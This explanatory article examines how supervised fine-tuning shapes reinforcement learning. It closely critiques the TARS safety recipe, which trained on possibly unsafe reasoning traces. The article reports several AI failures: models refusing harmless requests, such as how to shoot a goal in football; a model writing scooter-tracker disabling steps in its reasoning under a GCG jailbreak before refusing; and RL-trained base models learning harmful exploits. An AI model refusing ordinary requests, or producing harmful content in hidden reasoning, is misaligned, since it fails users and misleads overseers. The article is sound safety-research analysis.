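# Why deliberately imperfect demonstrations can make better starting points for reinforcement learning

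## How imitation and reinforcement learning are combined, and what the claim says

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Most tokens are words or parts of words. The model writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text, which is called pretraining. The model gains a lot of knowledge this way, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may continue with the same question about Germany, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows.

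That later training usually has two stages. In the first, the model imitates example answers. In the second, it makes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about how to design the first stage so that the second goes well, and some recommend examples that at first seem like bad teaching material.

### Learning from demonstrations

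A demonstration is an example answer that a model trains to imitate. It often includes a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. People write some demonstrations, and stronger models write most of the rest.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) goes through a demonstration token by token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that each demonstrated token becomes more probable. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the quantity that SFT makes as small as possible like this:

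$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a demonstration from the dataset *D*, *y<sub>t</sub>* is its token at position *t*, and *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the model with parameters *θ*. A demonstrated token adds about 0.7 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest toward the demonstrated tokens it was least likely to write.

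The formula has no term for whether the answer is right, so SFT imitates a wrong demonstration as faithfully as a correct one. It also gives no credit for alternatives to the demonstrated token. Because probabilities add up to one, raising that token's probability lowers the probability of other tokens, including any that would have led to a different and equally good solution.

The symbol *π* stands for the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. How far SFT moves the policy depends largely on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and the number of epochs, or passes over the data. According to Lambert, SFT typically uses a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller than pretraining does and runs for one or two epochs. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate fell from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in SFT.

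Light SFT means a low learning rate and few epochs, and heavy SFT means a high rate or many epochs. No agreed threshold separates them, and the raw numbers are hard to compare between projects, so "light" is best read as light relative to the other runs in the same experiment. For example, Olmo 3 used an SFT learning rate five to eight times higher than its predecessor, OLMo 2, partly because its software packs several examples into each training sequence, and the larger effective batches allow a higher rate.

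### Learning from the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training text. Each complete attempt at a prompt, called a rollout, receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded rollouts more likely.

For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. This is called RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. No such program exists for the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal, so developers score these with a second model, often one trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning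 Post-Training*, warns that such a model can score padded or flattering answers too highly. Flattery doesn't affect a program's score, but the program may still check the wrong thing.

A reward means little without a comparison, since a score of 1 is easy to get on an easy problem. Group-relative RL (GRPO), the method used in most of the experiments on this question, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt. In Verma's example, four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. It then makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and those in the two wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how far any single step can go.

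If all four attempts had failed, every score would equal the average, so every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. The same would happen if all four had succeeded. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, GRPO therefore learns just from mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and some fail.

The main reason for imitating first is that RL cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats SFT as essential when the model is unfamiliar with a task or cannot efficiently produce enough good attempts at it. SFT produces the starting policy, which is the model as it stands when RL begins, and RL learns from attempts sampled from that policy.

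In practice, training often has more stages. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made this style of training widely known in 2025, went through SFT, RL, another round of SFT largely on the RL model's own filtered outputs, and then more RL. The question of what makes a good starting policy comes up before each round of RL.

### Two ways to measure a starting policy

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the tokens' probabilities *p*, measured in nats. Suppose a model partway through an algebra problem has only three possible next tokens, "factor", "expand" and "substitute", and makes eight separate attempts from that point.

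| Probabilities of the three tokens | Entropy (nats) | Chance that all eight attempts take the same token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | below 0.1% |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 17% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 85% |

In the bottom row, all eight attempts will usually make the same choice. Entropy collapse is when entropy falls so far throughout an answer that a policy's attempts become nearly identical. High entropy is not good in itself, since a policy that spreads its probability over everything writes nonsense. Entropy also does not distinguish a choice between two methods from a choice between two ways of phrasing the same method. Papers also measure entropy differently. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports it for only the first token of the model's output, so its figure cannot be compared with an average over whole answers.

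The other measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For example, suppose a test has two problems. A narrow policy always solves the first and never solves the second, while a broad policy solves each of them 40% of the time. The narrow policy has the higher average pass@1, at 50% against 40%. With eight attempts per problem, the narrow policy still averages 50%, but the broad policy reaches 1 − 0.6<sup>8</sup>, or about 98%.

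GRPO with groups of eight would learn nothing from the narrow policy, because neither problem yields a mixed group. With the broad policy, it would get a mixed group nearly every time. The broad policy has more coverage, meaning that it gives good answers a workable probability across prompts. Pass@k is a rough measure of coverage, but it can be misleading when *k* is large. On questions with ten possible answers, for example, pure guessing achieves a pass@64 above 99%.

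### The usual assumption and the challenge to it

Intuitively, RL should start best from a model that has learned the best demonstrations as well as possible. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the working assumption of much of the field, sometimes argued for but more often taken for granted. The assumption suits the way companies divide the work. One team chooses data and training settings to get the highest score after SFT, then passes its best model to another team for RL.

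The argument for this is sensible. Better imitation of a stronger model should mean that more attempts succeed, so RL begins closer to the goal. SFT also takes little compute and is stable, because the model learns from every token of a demonstration, whereas RL must generate a whole attempt to obtain one score. Verma concludes that SFT should do as much as it can. Lambert puts "High-quality data is key to performance" first among the principles of instruction tuning, but adds later in the list that subsequent stages can recover from some noise in the demonstrations.

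RL selects among the policy's own attempts, so the value of a starting policy depends on the range of those attempts as well as their average quality, and thorough imitation can shrink that range. Yu and colleagues similarly describe how training harder on chosen tokens produces closer imitation but risks destroying the variety that RL needs to explore. The boldest version of this argument is in safety training, where Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, recommend brief SFT at a low learning rate, on several reasoning traces per prompt that "need not be perfectly safe".

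### Three claims that need separate evidence

That recommendation contains at least three claims, and one of them could be true while the others are false.

The dose claim is that light SFT prepares a model for RL better than heavy SFT. It concerns how strongly the model imitates the demonstrations, regardless of what they contain. It doesn't imply that skipping SFT would be better still. Testing the claim requires comparing models after the same RL, because a lightly trained model may well score lower when RL begins.

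The flaw claim is that wrong, roundabout or unsafe demonstrations may do no harm, or may even help. If flaws are harmless, developers can skip some expensive filtering. The claim that flaws help is much stronger and needs an explanation of how. The kind of flaw also matters, because RL does not correct all of them equally. A reward based on the final answer penalises habitual wrong answers, but not a needless detour that ends in the right place. RL penalises unsafe content only if the scoring model recognises it, and only on the kinds of prompt included in training.

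The variety claim is that demonstrations that differ from one another prepare a model better than uniform ones. They don't have to contain mistakes to be varied, since ten correct proofs can use ten different methods. Adding mistakes also doesn't make demonstrations varied if they all repeat the same one.

Two studies each test one claim separately from the others. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* trained a coding model with one SFT recipe, took five saved copies from between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, and ran GRPO from each. If the one-epoch copy ends up ahead, that supports the dose claim, but it is not evidence about flaws or variety, because every copy learned from the same material. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) kept the SFT and RL recipes fixed and varied the data instead. It drew two sets of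 equal size from a pool of solutions that had all passed a correctness check, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. Its results cannot show that wrong solutions are acceptable, because the pool was meant to contain none.

The claim about flaws is harder to isolate. An experiment can keep the prompts, the number of demonstrations and the epochs fixed while replacing correct solutions with incorrect ones, but the incorrect solutions may also be longer, more varied, or closer to what the model would have written unaided, and any of these could produce the difference in results. Kang and colleagues separate experiments that vary the training settings from experiments that vary the data, which helps, but a change to the data rarely changes only one thing. For example, a researcher who selects the shortest demonstrations will tend to select easier ones as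 well.

The claims may also interact. Light SFT could make flaws harmless because the model absorbs little of any demonstration. If so, finding no harm after one epoch would not show that flaws are harmless after ten. Roundabout demonstrations could help because they show a model checking its work and changing course, and correct demonstrations that also show this might work just as well.

The available kinds of evidence have different limits. A study that trains a model on a complete recipe can show that the recipe works, but if dose, flaws and variety all changed together, it cannot show which of them made the difference. Theory can explain why a starting policy limits what RL learns, under assumptions that real models may not meet. Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause, but each condition needs its own RL run, so they tend to use small models and tasks that a program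 can mark. Applying their results to large models or to safety is an inference. Comparing a model before and after RL indicates how much depends on the starting policy, but not which demonstrations would have produced a better one. Developers' own reports cover training at full scale, where few can afford to run the alternative for comparison, and companies choose what to publish. Experiments on the effects of unsafe demonstrations can expose damage that an accuracy score would miss, but an experiment that stops after SFT cannot show whether RL would have repaired it.

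## The safety-training experiment behind the claim

The advice to imitate briefly, using reasoning traces that may be unsafe, comes from a training recipe called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released it in July 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted a model to reason before deciding whether to help with a request, and for longer when the request is ambiguous. They described the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as "a premature SFT training stage" in an earlier abstract for the ICML conference, but changed "premature" to "lightweight" in the final version.

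### The recipe

Kim and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions but not to write reasoning traces. They took 1,000 harmful prompts from three public datasets and had DeepSeek-R1 respond to each one four times. After they removed responses with empty reasoning, about 3,600 demonstrations remained, which they did not filter for safety. They argued that SFT only had to teach the model what reasoning about a request looks like, and that RL would then reward the safe behaviour.

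Early experiments that used only harmful prompts during RL gave a good reason for removing the empty traces. In those experiments, the model drifted toward the shortest reasoning it had seen during SFT. When the demonstrations included empty traces, the model stopped reasoning and refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football. A bare refusal earns full reward on a harmful prompt, so RL amplified this flaw instead of correcting it.

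The standard version of TARS used three epochs of SFT at a learning rate of 0.00003. The resulting model wrote long, repetitive traces and sometimes gave bad advice. When asked for a payday loan rate that would maximise profit without breaking the law, it gave the legal maximum as 36% and then suggested charging 38% or 39%.

The RL stage then used GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with eight attempts per prompt. Some of the harmful prompts came from an automated search for requests that the SFT model handled badly. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and half were ambiguous requests that only sounded harmful, such as one for a tutorial on setting up a clearly fictional parody account of a public figure.

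The reward depended on the type of prompt. For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's Moderation API scored the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment, with higher scores meaning more harm. If *m* is the highest of these scores, the safety reward is

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer whose worst score was 0.05 therefore earned 1, and one whose worst score was 0.4 earned 0.6. For harmless and ambiguous prompts, a model trained on general human preferences scored how well the answer served the request, from 0 to 1. For all prompts, an attempt that did not mark its reasoning off from its answer earned 0.

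The separate helpfulness reward kept the model from learning to refuse everything. When training used harmful prompts alone, the average reward reached 0.999 while the average response shrank to about 350 tokens. *AlphaAlign* (2025), another RL method for safety training, also uses a separate helpfulness reward, and removing that reward damaged the model's general abilities.

### Measuring safety against needless refusal

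A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so Kim and colleagues measured both how well a model resists attacks and how often it refuses harmless questions. For attacks, they used HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful behaviours, combined with four attack methods called GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP. The defence success rate is the share of attacks that fail to get a harmful answer. For harmless questions, they used the safe part of XSTest, which contains questions that an overcautious model might refuse, including the one about football. The compliance rate is the share of these questions that the model does not refuse.

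For each recipe, the researchers trained five models, with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the RL data. More harmful prompts made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless questions. The five models are plotted as a curve, and one recipe beats another if it is safer at the same level of compliance with harmless questions. Comparing single models could mislead, because a recipe can look safer just by refusing more.

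TARS had a better curve than three alternatives trained on the same prompts with similar compute: more SFT, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL without reasoning traces. The difference was sometimes large. The version of TARS trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts resisted 94% of PAIR attacks when it completed its reasoning properly, compared with 73% for the model given more SFT.

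Kim and colleagues also tried to improve the SFT alternative by generating 16 responses per prompt and keeping the eight with the highest rewards. The model still did not resist attacks well, so better-selected demonstrations were no substitute for RL in this setting. The researchers did not follow this training with RL, so we don't know whether these demonstrations would have produced a better starting policy.

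### Three strengths of imitation

The evidence for light SFT is a comparison of three starting policies. In the main text, Kim and colleagues compare only the standard version and a heavier one, and report that the heavier one led to a narrower and worse curve after RL. An appendix adds a lighter version, which changes how the results should be interpreted. For each policy, they generated eight responses to every harmless RL prompt before RL began and scored them with the helpfulness reward.

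| | Lightest | Middle (standard TARS) | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average score of eight responses | 0.8931 | 0.9118 | 0.8486 |
| Best score of eight responses | 0.9470 | 0.9496 | 0.9122 |
| Best minus average | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| Trade-off after RL | Worst | Best | In between |

The model with the middle amount of SFT had the best trade-off after RL. The model with the most SFT had overfitted, and its error on held-out demonstrations was rising. It still finished RL with a modestly better trade-off than the model with the least SFT, which had not learned the demonstrations well enough. The result supports using a moderate amount of SFT, which looks a lot like the ordinary advice to avoid both underfitting and overfitting.

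The lowest learning rate in the experiment gave the worst of the three results. The project's website, Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS*, summarizes the lesson more simply, stating that early stopping and a low learning rate lead to more varied responses and a better trade-off.

The three settings are also far apart, so the best one could be well above or below the one they chose. The learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs, a crude measure of how heavily each model was trained, varies across them in the ratio 1 to 3 to 20. The heaviest run increased both the rate and the number of epochs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the higher rate or the extra epochs caused the damage. Even the standard TARS rate is three times the peak SFT rate of OLMo 2, a much larger model.

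The choice of RL prompts might also have favoured the middle setting. The automated search looked for prompts that exposed weaknesses in the SFT model, and Kim and colleagues do not describe repeating it for the lighter and heavier versions. If all three versions used the same prompts, many of those prompts targeted the middle version's weaknesses. Kim and colleagues also report no repeated runs for this comparison, which matters most for the small difference between the heaviest and lightest versions.

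The claim that too little SFT is harmful is easier to believe because other work supports it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for safety with and without an SFT stage before RL. The version with SFT earned higher rewards at all three points measured during training. However, that comparison tests whether to use SFT at all, and it measures training rewards rather than safety on new prompts.

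### Did variety make the difference?

Kim and colleagues suggest that the middle setting did best because it left the model with more varied responses, which gave RL more to explore. Their evidence is the best-of-eight score, which they compare to pass@k. The middle setting scored highest, at 0.9496.

But the best-of-eight score ranks the other two models in the wrong order. The lightest model scored 0.9470, almost level with the middle one, yet had the worst trade-off after RL. The heaviest scored far lower, at 0.9122, and ended with a better trade-off than the lightest. If the best of eight responses indicated how much a model could gain from RL, the lightest model should have come a close second.

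The best-of-eight score also mixes variety with quality. A model that writes the same excellent response eight times scores high with no variety. Subtracting the average score removes some of this effect. The difference is largest for the heaviest model and smallest for the middle one, which won, so by this measure the winning model had the least varied responses.

That subtraction is also flawed, because scores cannot go above 1, which leaves a model with a high average less room for its best response to stand out. One way to adjust for this is to measure how much of the distance between the average and 1 the best response covers. It covers about 50% for the model with the lightest SFT, 43% for the middle one and 42% for the heaviest. This fits the idea that lighter SFT preserves more variety, but the model with the most variety did worst after RL. None of these measures ranks the three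 models in the order they finished.

They also measure only differences in score. Eight responses could take eight different approaches and all score 0.95, or they could repeat one approach with an occasional failure that lowers the average. Comparing the content of the responses would be more informative. Because GRPO rescales the scores within each group, the size of the differences matters less than whether there are any.

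Another possible explanation is that every SFT demonstration responded to a harmful prompt, whereas the scores come from harmless ones. Six epochs of this training at a high learning rate may have made the model worse at ordinary requests, for example by making it more likely to treat them as harmful. This model's average score was 0.849, against 0.912 for the middle model. A model that is less helpful at the start of RL could well refuse more at the end, however varied its responses were. This wouldn't explain why the lightest model came last, but underfitting might.

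No comparable figures exist for the three models' responses to harmful prompts, where the variety that matters is between safe and unsafe answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this variety in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They applied ordinary GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. In half of the groups of eight responses, all eight were unsafe, so those groups provided no training signal. On difficult prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high during training, and those responses became more varied in meaning.

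More variety is therefore not enough. If a model has only a 1% chance of giving a safe answer to some prompt, a group of eight answers will include both safe and unsafe ones only about 8% of the time, however varied the unsafe answers are. Chen and colleagues fixed this partly by adding imitation back into RL, so that for harmful prompts the model also trained on a safe reference response. Their full method reduced average safety errors on all four models they tested. On Qwen3-4B, errors fell from 22.6% to 1.7%, whereas plain GRPO had slightly increased them. The method includes several other changes, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the safe demonstrations. Still, the result suggests that clean examples are useful specifically when a model's own attempts are uniformly bad.

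### Unsafe demonstrations were never put to the test

All three starting policies learned from the same demonstrations but differed in how strongly they imitated them, so comparing the policies provides no evidence on whether unsafe demonstrations help or harm.

Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the 3,600 traces were unsafe, so the share could be tiny or substantial. The two examples in the main text are harmless. In one, DeepSeek-R1 declines to teach someone how to steal wallets, and in the other it answers a question about beating up a bigger person with advice on dealing with conflict. If the unsafe share was tiny, the success of TARS is little evidence of how much unsafe material a starting policy can tolerate.

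Their wording is also stronger in some places than in others. In the introduction, they describe starting from "imperfect, exploratory reasoning traces" as critical for improvement through RL. In the recipe, they say only that the traces don't have to be perfectly safe, which is a reason to skip a filtering step. They also suggest, as future research, that ideal reasoning traces could improve safety further while reducing refusals, so they probably don't think the flaws themselves cause the improvement.

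A direct test would run the same SFT and RL on the unfiltered traces and on a filtered set of equal size. A third set with extra unsafe traces would show whether any harm grows with their number. Kim and colleagues collected four traces per prompt for variety, and every version of TARS learned from several. Testing the variety claim would require also training a version on one trace per prompt, which they did not do.

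Another gap is that the reward scores only the answer, so the model can earn the full reward even if it works out how to do something harmful in its reasoning before politely refusing. If SFT teaches the model to write unsafe reasoning, RL doesn't directly train it to stop. The main safety tests also score only the answer whenever the model marks where its reasoning ends.

In one of the printed examples, a model under a GCG attack wrote instructions for disabling the GPS tracker on a rental scooter in its reasoning, then refused the request in its final answer. The final answer was safe, but anyone who can read the trace can see the instructions. Because the attack was designed to disrupt the reasoning, the example does not show that the demonstrations caused the problem. But if they had, neither the reward nor the main safety score could have detected it.

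*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that rewarding the reasoning helps. Its method scores both the final answer and the part of the reasoning about whether a request is safe. On Qwen3-1.7B, attacks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 22.3% of the time when the reward covered only the answer, and 15.8% when it covered both.

TARS also assumes that RL will repair what SFT gets wrong, which depends on the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a case in which RL instead damaged what SFT had taught. Through SFT, a model learned a safety procedure for medication refill requests that included asking extra questions, and it scored +0.195 on high-risk cases. Plain GRPO then raised its overall score from +0.318 to +0.431, because the model asked fewer unnecessary questions, but its score on high-risk cases fell to +0.032,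 below the original model's +0.151 before any SFT. A rising average reward can therefore hide the loss of the behaviour that SFT was meant to teach. The study did not test a lighter SFT stage, so it can't show whether one would have fared better.

### The proposed follow-up and later tests

TARS started from a model that had already learned to refuse many harmful requests. Kim and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to study, starting instead from models that have had no safety training or have been deliberately trained to be harmful. They think such models might explore more during RL and end up safer. This takes the idea of an imperfect starting point much further than including a few unsafe demonstrations.

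*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL, But Direction Depends on Environment Design* (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models without instruction or safety training, using the same GRPO setup as for their instruction-tuned counterparts. In one test environment, both learned to exploit the situation in harmful ways, while instruction-tuned chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behaviour. Safety training had made harmful actions so rare that RL seldom reinforced them.

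The proposed experiment would be different because its reward would penalise harmful answers rather than let models earn reward by causing harm. A wider range of behaviour could give RL more useful comparisons if the reward is reliable, but would give it more harmful behaviour to reinforce if the reward is unreliable. The models without safety training also had not learned to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training.

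Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of light and heavy SFT in safety training. The closest thing to an outside test of TARS is by Wei and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their own method. They trained three newer models and measured how often WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, checking both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content.

| Model | Original | TARS | Plain GRPO | RAPO |
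|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 35.3% | 38.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% | 26.7% | 31.4% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5B | 68.7% | 44.6% | 42.5% | 5.6% |

TARS made all three models much safer, but they also refused more harmless requests. Their compliance on XSTest fell from 96–99% to 92–94%. TARS did only slightly better than plain GRPO, and slightly worse on the DeepSeek model. RAPO did far better on these attacks, with similar compliance.

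These results are encouraging for the general approach of combining SFT with RL on a mixture of prompts, but they don't test the advice about demonstrations. Wei and colleagues trained TARS on their own data instead of the original unfiltered traces from DeepSeek-R1. The model being trained had written the safety reasoning in their data under explicit instructions, at a level of detail suited to each prompt. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a competing method, and it changes the models and data at once, so it cannot show which part of TARS limited its performance.

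## Theory: how the starting policy sets what RL can learn

In the safety experiment, a moderate amount of imitation worked best, but the experiment couldn't establish why. Some fairly simple mathematics helps explain this by showing how imitation affects the alternatives a policy might have tried, how many useful comparisons RL then gets, and which answers RL can realistically reach. Most of this mathematics treats each answer as a separate option with its own score. In a real model, every adjustment affects many answers at once, so the mathematical results describe tendencies and don't predict particular runs.

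### What a step of imitation does to the alternatives

A language model gives each possible next token *v* a score *z<sub>v</sub>*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the demonstration has token *y* at this point, the SFT loss is −log *π*(*y*). Its slope with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = \pi(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

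where the last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. A training step moves against the slope. With learning rate *η*, it raises the demonstrated token's score by *η*(1 − *π*(*y*)) and lowers every other token's score by *ηπ*(*v*). Each alternative loses score in proportion to its current probability.

In the earlier algebra problem, the policy gives "factor" a probability of 50%, "expand" 30% and "substitute" 20%. One step with *η* = 1 on a demonstration that uses "factor" raises "factor" to 68% and lowers "expand" to 18% and "substitute" to 14%.

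But an alternative to the demonstrated choice can sometimes gain probability. Suppose the model gives "expand" 90%, "substitute" 9% and the demonstrated "factor" 1%. The same training step lowers the score of "expand" much more than that of "substitute". "Factor" rises to 6%, and "substitute" rises to 17% even though its own score fell. A little training on an unfamiliar demonstration can therefore spread the policy's probability over more options, before repeated training concentrates it on the demonstrated one.

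If the three tokens start out equally likely and every demonstration uses "factor", then for small steps, how much the policy narrows depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Learning rate × steps | Probability of "factor" | Chance that all eight attempts use "factor" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | below 0.1% |
| 1 | 54% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 92% | 54% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 95% |

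(These rates apply directly to the scores, so they aren't comparable with the learning rates of real networks.)

Varied demonstrations change the probabilities that training moves the policy toward. If a share *q*(*v*) of the demonstrations use token *v* at this point, the average slope is *π*(*v*) − *q*(*v*), which is zero only when the policy matches those shares. Ten demonstrations split five, three and two among the methods move the policy toward 50%, 30% and 20%. Ten that all use "factor" move it toward 100% for "factor", and so does one demonstration repeated ten times.

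Real models can come close to this. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 1,500 short answers, half beginning "I am Alice" and half "I am Bob". The fine-tuned model used each name about half the time.

Matching the demonstrations has a drawback when they are an incomplete sample. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work through the simplest case, with two possible outcomes, one of them rare. The best-fitting model copies the frequencies in the dataset, so if the dataset contains no example of the rare outcome, the model gives it a probability of zero. A teacher that uses some method 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never using it in twenty demonstrations. If that happens, SFT carried to the end would erase the method from the student, whereas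 SFT that stops early leaves some of the probability the student gave it before. This is probably the best theoretical argument for light SFT, although stopping early also preserves whatever was wrong with the student.

Basic RL multiplies the same slope by each attempt's reward. The blog post *SFT is bad RL* points out that SFT looks like RL on the teacher's answers with every reward set to 1, even for wrong answers. The post recommends using real rewards where they are available, so that the student copies a poor demonstration only while its own attempts are worse. Under this approach, the value of a flawed demonstration depends on both the flaw and how well the student already performs.

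### How many comparisons RL gets

GRPO learns from mixed groups, so the next step is to count them. Suppose each attempt at a prompt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a group has *G* attempts. All of them succeed with probability *p<sup>G</sup>*, and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>. The rest of the time the group is mixed:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

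The expected variance of the rewards within a group measures how strong the comparison is. If the average reward in a group is *r̄*, the variance of its 0s and 1s is *r̄*(1 − *r̄*). The expected value of *r̄* is *p*, and that of *r̄*<sup>2</sup> is *p*<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*)/*G*. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{variance}] = p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

| Success chance *p* | Mixed groups, *G* = 8 | Expected variance, *G* = 8 |
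|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.219 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.140 |
| 0.083 | 50% | 0.067 |
| 0.02 | 15% | 0.017 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.0009 |

When the success rate is below about 0.083, most groups of eight carry no signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* gives thresholds of 0.159 for groups of four, 0.042 for sixteen and 0.021 for thirty-two. Doubling the group size only about halves the threshold, so a policy that almost never succeeds needs very large groups before most of them carry a signal. In ordinary GRPO, the share of mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, matters more than the reward variance, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same overall weight.

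A broad policy can give RL more to learn from than a narrow one even when it is much less accurate. Suppose policy A always solves 40 of 100 prompts and never solves the other 60, while policy B solves each prompt 20% of the time. A is twice as accurate, but it produces no mixed groups, while B produces about 83. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about equally accurate policies, and in a small test, the more varied of two starting policies produced more mixed groups despite a slightly lower solve rate.

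The example also shows why the formula shouldn't be applied to average accuracy. Given A's average of 40%, it would predict 98% mixed groups, when the true figure is zero. Because the formula is concave, averaging first always overstates the signal unless every prompt is equally hard. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion* averages first, and estimates that 85% of groups carried no signal for one badly collapsed model with 2% accuracy. The real share was probably higher, and the paper probably also underestimates it for the models it places safely above the threshold.

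However, a high share of mixed groups isn't valuable in itself. A policy that solves all 100 prompts every time has no mixed groups and doesn't need them. Suppose a developer added wrong demonstrations until policy A solved its 40 easy prompts only half the time. Nearly all 40 would then give mixed groups, but RL would only be recovering accuracy that SFT had removed. B's advantage over A comes from the 60 prompts that A can't solve.

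In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of counting directly. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They controlled how often the training games showed that switch. Before RL, they calculated how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched in time and won. The model had about a one in ten chance of learning to switch with 10 such groups over a whole run, an even chance with about 35, and about a nine in ten chance with 80.

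When the training games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. RL cut the switch's already small probability by a quarter to a half because it kept rewarding the key. These models did get mixed groups, but training on them only reinforced what already worked. With four to eight times as much RL, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level did learn to switch, so whether a behavior is too rare to learn depends partly on how much RL a developer runs.

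Two of their findings complicate the simple picture. First, with the total number of attempts fixed, small groups did better: 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A large group is more likely to contain a success, but larger groups also mean fewer of them. Second, learning carried over between problems. In one run, no attempt used the alternative tool on a particular obstacle, yet the probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because the model had learned a general rule from other obstacles. A model can therefore still improve on a prompt where it has almost no chance of success if related prompts exercise the same skill. The models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and all the puzzles had the same structure, which should make carry-over unusually easy. The figure of 35 is specific to that set-up.

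### Which successes RL multiplies

Suppose a policy chooses between a few complete answers, with probabilities *π<sub>i</sub>* set by scores *θ<sub>i</sub>* and rewards *r<sub>i</sub>*. The slope of the average reward *r̄* with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

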